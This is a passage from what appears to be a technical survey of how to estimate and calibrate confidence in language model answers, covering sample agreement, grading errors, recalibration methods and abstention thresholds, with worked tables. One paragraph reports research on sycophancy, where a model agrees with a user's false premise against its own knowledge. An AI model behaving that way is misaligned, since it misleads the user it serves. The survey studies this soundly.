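| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 87.6% |

Facts with better-known neighbours were about 10 to 12 points more secure. The losses were much smaller than the fall to 33.8% in the pilot, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of interference. Reconsidering helped every model, but reasoning before the first answer did not help consistently and made the losses larger for Qwen2.5-32B.

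The neighbour score requires known answers to every neighbour question, so a system cannot calculate it for an arbitrary new question. The study also used only facts the models initially had right, so it doesn't show whether a model with a firmly held false belief would keep that belief when given a document that corrects it.

The same concern applies to Xu and colleagues' proposal to train a model to keep its answer when the surrounding text changes. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 new facts. When the context was misleading, its accuracy on those facts was 61%, compared with 33% after the best alternative training. This helps when the learned answer is right, but the researchers warn that it could also make false information harder to correct. A more cautious approach is to ask the question with and without the added text and check the source if the answer changes.

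### Common misconceptions and false premises

We should expect a model that has learned to predict text to repeat popular falsehoods confidently and consistently. If nine out of ten passages on a subject repeat the same false claim, the model must give that claim a probability of about 0.9 to predict them well. Such a model is calibrated to what people write rather than to what is true. Its samples will mostly repeat the claim, especially at a low temperature, although later training can correct particular misconceptions.

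The trivia study by Meyer and colleagues shows that this kind of error persists in recent models. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors, all three additional samples supported the wrong answer, as they did for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The repeated mistakes included one about the origin of the ambulance and one about a boxer.

Stated confidence identified these models' errors better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. The models made so few errors that these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a model can repeat a wrong answer while stating lower confidence in it. Averaging the two scores brought no reliable improvement. Using a second model may not help either, because many models choose the same wrong options. Checking an outside source is safer, and Meyer and colleagues recommend using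 confidence to decide which answers to check.

A *false premise* has a similar effect, except that the falsehood comes from the question. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has no right answer, because he won only one. If every sampled answer is based on that premise, the answers may still agree on a year, but their agreement would show only which year best fits the premise.

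Hu and colleagues describe the extreme case as *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's false premise even though it contradicts the model's own knowledge. In their terms, the model places too much confidence in the user and too little in that knowledge. They do not measure how often samples agree in such cases, so it is unclear how much this affects agreement scores. Before asking what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a system could ask separately whether he won two. The model could then reject the premise, although it might still repeat a common misconception.

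### Grading errors that resemble bad confidence scores

Faulty answer keys can make a sound confidence score look overconfident. In the trivia study, one key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model correctly answered eight. String matching also rejected answers that differed from the key only in form, such as "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell".

Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong. For DeepSeek, four of the 14 apparent errors were right answers, and one came from a disputed question, which they removed. These corrections raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%, and the same audit raised Claude's from 88% to 92%. The team did not check the answers marked right, so they could not find any that were wrong.

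Automatic graders that measure word overlap can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A common measure, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference, in order, with the share of the reference's words that the answer matches. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, and a grader with a typical threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and passes.

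Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favouring any confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors related to the confidence score bias the comparison between scores. For example, the probability of an answer's text falls with length, and ROUGE-L F1 also favours short answers, so a correlation between the two can reflect length rather than correctness.

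For example, suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 40 in each group are correct. Shortness is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects all 40 correct long answers, it accepts 40 short answers and rejects 10 short and 50 long ones. The measured AUROC of shortness is then 50/60 + ½ × 10/60, or 0.92.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in a test of eight confidence scores with seven graders. Under overlap grading, the number of words or characters in an answer was competitive with real confidence scores. When language models graded the answers, length ranked last. The model graders also came closest to human judgements on 450 answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly reports that methods for detecting false answers performed much worse when the grader was a model checked by humans instead of an overlap measure.

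*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that model graders often prefer longer responses. This does not conflict with Santilli and colleagues' findings, because the bias concerns choosing between two responses, and their graders compared one short answer with a reference. A grader can also make the same errors as the model it grades, especially if the same model produces the confidence scores. In Meyer and colleagues' separate check of biographical claims, Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and human reviewers overturned 15 of those labels.

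## Turning the signals into a usable probability

If eight of ten samples agree on an answer, the probability that it is correct may still be well below 80%, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

How closely the share of matching answers tracks accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) took one answer per question from small reasoning models and measured confidence as the share of 100 further samples that matched it. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on maths problems but 0.144 on science and trivia questions. *Recalibration* deals with this by fitting a function, usually on questions with known answers, that turns raw scores into probabilities.

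### Fitting agreement to accuracy

Suppose a model answers 500 labelled questions ten times each. The table groups the questions by how many of the ten answers matched the most common one. The last two columns show probabilities from two recalibration methods.

| Samples that agree | Questions | Right | Observed accuracy | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 19% | 25% |
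| 5 of 10 | 40 | 14 | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| 6 of 10 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| 7 of 10 | 50 | 18 | 36% | 49% | 38% |
| 8 of 10 | 60 | 33 | 55% | 61% | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 80 | 52 | 65% | 71% | 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 180 | 153 | 85% | 80% | 85% |

The raw share of matching samples overstates accuracy at every level, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20. For example, an answer that eight samples support is right only 55% of the time. Using the observed accuracy at each level instead would give noisy estimates. Accuracy falls from 40% to 36% between six and seven matching samples, which is well within chance for groups of 50.

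*Temperature scaling*, the correction that Kadavath and colleagues used on their RLHF models, here divides the log-odds of a score $s$ by one fitted number $T$:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Scores of 0.5 and 1 stay the same for every $T$, so no temperature can fit this table, where unanimous answers are right 85% of the time and answers with six votes 40% of the time. The method suits token probabilities better because they rarely equal 1.

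*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a slope and a shift:

$$p=\sigma(as+b).$$

The best fit here is $a=4.68$ and $b=-3.30$. Fitting only two numbers takes little data, but it forces the probabilities onto an S-shaped curve, which in this case is too high in the middle and too low at the top.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed accuracy at each level and merges neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order, repeating until none are. Here only the levels with six and seven votes are out of order, so it merges them into one group with 38 right answers out of 100 and gives both a probability of 38%. The result follows the data closely, including some of its noise. With only 60 questions at eight votes, for example, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 42% to 68%.

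None of these functions moves a lower score above a higher one, so improving a score's calibration may not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a lower ECE may not help

*Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) showed this problem in an older kind of question-answering system, in which one model retrieved Wikipedia passages and another selected a few words from them as the answer. The system was right on 32.9% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE there from 0.271 to 0.040. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions, scaling put every confidence value between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

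The researchers therefore proposed *MacroCE*, which averages the error separately over the $n_r$ right answers and the $n_w$ wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{\text{right}}(1-s_i)+\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{\text{wrong}}s_i\right].$$

MacroCE equals (1 − gap) / 2, where the gap is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. Any constant score has a gap of zero and so a MacroCE of 0.5, even the constant that reduces ECE to zero. On Natural Questions, temperature scaling lowered MacroCE only from 0.436 to 0.425, so the gap grew from about 13 to 15 percentage points.

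MacroCE is also flawed, because it rewards extreme scores even when they are inaccurate as probabilities. For example, 100 answers with a confidence of 0.7 and 100 with 0.5, all perfectly calibrated, have a MacroCE of 0.48. Changing the 0.7 scores to 1 and the 0.5 scores to 0 lowers it to 0.40, although only 70% of the answers now scored 1 are correct. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need intermediate confidence values.

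The paper's own method, ConsCal, compares the final model's answer with those of five versions saved during training, and sets confidence to 1 if enough of them match and to 0 otherwise. MacroCE fell to 0.317, but ECE was 0.331. Five separately trained models did almost as well, with a MacroCE of 0.322, so most of the benefit probably came from agreement in general, not specifically from using versions of the same model.

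In a small study, people judged whether the system's answers were right. The measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that people accept. Their F1 was 0.46 without a confidence score, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. They would have scored 0.64 if they had always followed ConsCal.

### Combining several signals

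A better ranking needs more information than one score contains. CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines an answer's probability with its similarity to other samples. For an answer $y$ to question $x$ and $M$ further samples $y_i$, its uncertainty is

$$U=-\ln P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\mathrm{sim}(y,y_i)\bigr).$$

An answer with a probability of 0.5 and an average dissimilarity of 0.4 has an uncertainty of 0.69 × 0.4 = 0.28. If all the samples match, the uncertainty is 0 however low the probability is, so CoCoA assigns no uncertainty to an error that the model repeats every time. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest using the larger of the two uncertainties instead when mistakes have serious consequences.

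A test of CoCoA used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and ten samples per question. The confidence scores came from rescaling the uncertainties in each dataset so that the lowest became 1 and the highest, after trimming outliers, became 0. A score of 0.8 therefore describes how uncertain an answer is relative to the others in its dataset, not an 80% chance that it is right.

| Dataset | ECE, answer probability | ECE, CoCoA | ECE, best other method | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, CoCoA |
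|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.113 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.838 | 0.786 |

CoCoA had the lowest ECE on only two of the four datasets, although the paper calls it the most reliable method overall. On GSM8K, ranking answers by their probability alone worked better than ranking them by CoCoA.

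Another approach is to learn a weight for each signal. UQLM, a Python toolkit from CVS Health, takes a weighted average of scores based on agreement, token probabilities and the verdicts of models acting as judges. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, choose the weights that give the best AUROC or F1 on a set of graded answers. They tested the toolkit on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 extra samples per question.

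On answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, the weighted average had a higher F1 than the best single score only on GSM8K (0.62 versus 0.58). It tied on two benchmarks and was slightly worse on three. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows in advance which single score will be best. The average may be useful mainly because it avoids the risk of choosing a bad one. Since neither AUROC nor F1 requires the scores to be probabilities, the average still needs recalibration.

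An *auxiliary calibrator* is a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is right. MoRE's random forest is one example. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained BERT, a small language model, to read a question with several models' answers and output the probability that each answer is right. They call this Calib-n, and the version that reads only one model's answer Calib-1. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, averaged over five large models, using a prompt without examples.

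| Score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Answer probability with Platt scaling | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Calib-1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Calib-n | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Calib-n with Platt scaling | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on graded answers, and seeing the other models' answers adds little. A version of Calib-1 trained with more weight on badly predicted answers most often gave the best result across all the datasets and prompts.

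Oddly, Platt scaling made Calib-n worse. With $a$ and $b$ set to 0, Platt scaling gives a constant confidence of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Scores above 0.25 therefore suggest a poor fit, so this result is weak evidence about Platt scaling in general.

### Learning from pairs of unlabelled answers

All of these fitted methods need graded answers. Zollo and colleagues propose *Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration* (BASC), which replaces the grades with agreement. The model answers each question in a calibration set twice, and BASC records only whether the two answers match.

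One match says little about one question, but many matches together are informative. Suppose 100 answers have token probabilities near 0.9, and a second sample matches 70 of them. The average self-consistency of such answers is then about 0.7, even though nobody has measured it for any single question. If $U$ is the score of the first answer, $B$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is the answer's true self-consistency, then

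$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid U]=\mathbb{E}[A\mid U].$$

BASC fits an isotonic regression to the pairs of $U$ and $B$. To use the fit, the system generates one answer, computes its score and looks up the fitted value. The score can be the token probability or the output of a small classifier. BASC trains this classifier on separate pairs to predict a match from the model's internal activations.

The researchers tested BASC on 36 combinations of models and datasets, with 400 unlabelled calibration questions in each. The last row of the table shows results for the same two-stage method trained on correct answers instead of matches.

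| Score | Answers needed in use | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probability | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a classifier, two answers per training question | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 101 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Trained on correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

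BASC has a lower ECE than the agreement it tries to predict, probably because its scores are less extreme, which lets opposite errors cancel. But its AUROC is much lower, so a system that generates only one answer is worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On token probabilities, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt or temperature scaling, while on the classifier's scores the three methods had similar ECEs.

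BASC has a mathematical guarantee for self-consistency, but not for correctness, that requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. The guarantee is an upper bound on the average gap between the reported confidence and self-consistency. This bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs used for the isotonic fit, so halving it takes about 64 times as many pairs. The authors say the bound is loose for sets as small as theirs.

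For the reported confidence $S$ and correctness $C$, the remaining error satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[C\mid S]-S\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb{E}[A\mid S]-S\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[C-A\mid S]\bigr|.$$

The guarantee limits only the first term on the right. Suppose answers with a reported confidence of 0.9 recur 90% of the time but are right 60% of the time. BASC then meets its guarantee, but its confidence is 30 points too high. More unlabelled pairs would not reveal this error.

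### Calibration within groups of questions

A score can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular kinds of question. *Multicalibration* requires it to be calibrated within every group $g$ in a chosen collection:

$$\Pr(C=1\mid S=t,\ g)=t\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and every } g.$$

The groups can overlap, so one question might count as medical, legal and numerical at once.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from computer security. Among answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%), but only because two errors cancelled out. Accuracy was 50.0% when several answers were seriously considered in the model's written reasoning, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers.

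Their procedure starts with any confidence score and a set of graded answers. For each combination of group and score level, it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy and multiplies the result by the share of answers in that combination. Where this product is largest, it replaces the score with the observed accuracy, then repeats the process until the error in every group is small. If 10% of the graded answers have a score of 0.8 but only half of those are right, changing their score to 0.5 lowers the Brier score on the graded set by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009.

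The researchers applied this to Qwen3-8B, starting from P(True). Some groups were based on topic, and others on a second model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. The table shows Brier scores on new questions. The second row is the score from always stating the model's overall accuracy.

| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
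|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant confidence | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On the two MMLU tests, ordinary recalibration was barely better than the constant, so P(True) contained little useful information there. The groups helped because they added information about the question and the reasoning. Unlike the simple functions above, multicalibration can use this information to give different probabilities to two answers with the same raw score.

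The same procedure could start from agreement, though this study did not test that. The procedure offers no protection for groups that nobody thought to include, and each included group needs enough graded answers to estimate its accuracy.

### When the questions or the model change

A function fitted to one model's answers on one set of questions can make the probabilities less accurate for other questions or models. Qwen3-8B was right on 83% of MMLU questions but only 21% of PopQA questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted an ordinary recalibration on PopQA and applied it to MMLU, the Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.233 to 0.439. Even high confidence scores usually went with wrong answers on PopQA's hard questions, and the function carried that pattern over to MMLU. A function fitted on MMLU-Pro, which resembles MMLU more closely, lowered the Brier score to 0.142, almost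 as good as the result from fitting on MMLU itself.

Corrections based only on the reasoning groups transferred better. They gave a Brier score of 0.240 on MMLU when fitted on PopQA. Signs of doubt in the reasoning may mean much the same thing in different subjects.

Smaller changes have smaller effects. The temperature that Si and colleagues fitted on Natural Questions lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.410 to 0.125, a large improvement, but ECE on Natural Questions itself was 0.040. With BASC, a function fitted to token probabilities on one set of maths problems had an average ECE of 0.140 on another, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities. The version with a trained classifier had an ECE of 0.095.

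These studies did not test whether a fitted function stays accurate when a developer replaces the model, but there is good reason to expect that it won't. A function fitted on GPT-4.1 mini, for example, would have overestimated the accuracy of GPT-4.1, whose samples agreed more often without being right more often. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature or the way the system groups answers can also change how likely an answer is to be correct when eight of ten samples agree on it.

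A small graded sample can reveal a serious shift. If the fitted probabilities average 70% but only 58 of 100 new answers are right, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, and refitting the function would be sensible.

### Deciding whether to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. This is positive when

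$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% for $c=1$ and, as in the earlier example, 80% for $c=4$. The table shows the total points these thresholds give on the 500 questions in the first example.

| Rule | $c=1$ | $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | −500 |
| Answer if the raw share is above the threshold | 132 | −15 |
| Answer if the isotonic probability is above the threshold | 156 | 45 |

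With $c=1$, using the raw share makes the system answer 100 questions whose answers got six or seven votes. Only 38 of those answers are right, so the system loses 24 points on them. With $c=4$, the raw share makes it also accept answers with nine votes, which are right 65% of the time, and this turns a gain into a loss. With the isotonic probabilities, the system accepts only unanimous answers. Platt scaling gives those answers a probability of 79.9%, just under the threshold, so the system would never answer and earn nothing. A function therefore has to fit well near the threshold in particular. The gains would probably be a little smaller on new questions, because the example uses the same questions for fitting and testing.

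Overconfidence loses more points as the penalty rises. If the true probability is $d$ below the threshold, answering loses $(1+c)d$ points on average. An answer whose confidence just reaches the threshold but is 0.1 too high therefore loses an average of 0.2 points when $c=1$ and 0.5 when $c=4$. The jury of nine small models had an average confidence of 99.1% but an accuracy of 76.9%, so at $c=4$ it would answer nearly everything and lose about 0.15 points per question.

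A fixed cutoff can fail in the other direction when mistakes are cheap. Hobelsberger and colleagues measured accuracy and coverage when the system answered only if CoCoA's score was above 0.8. Their figures imply these average points per question:

| Dataset | $c=1$, answer all | $c=1$, score above 0.8 | $c=4$, answer all | $c=4$, score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.18 |
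| SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.22 | 0.39 | −0.96 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.18 |

The cutoff helps on every dataset when $c=4$, but only on TriviaQA when $c=1$. On BoolQ with $c=1$, it withholds about two thirds of the answers, and 73% of the withheld answers are right, so the system loses more than half of its points.

Abstaining may also carry a penalty, for example to account for the time of the person who takes over the question. If that penalty is $a$, the threshold falls to $(c-a)/(1+c)$. With $c=4$ and $a=0.5$, the system should answer when the probability is above 70%.
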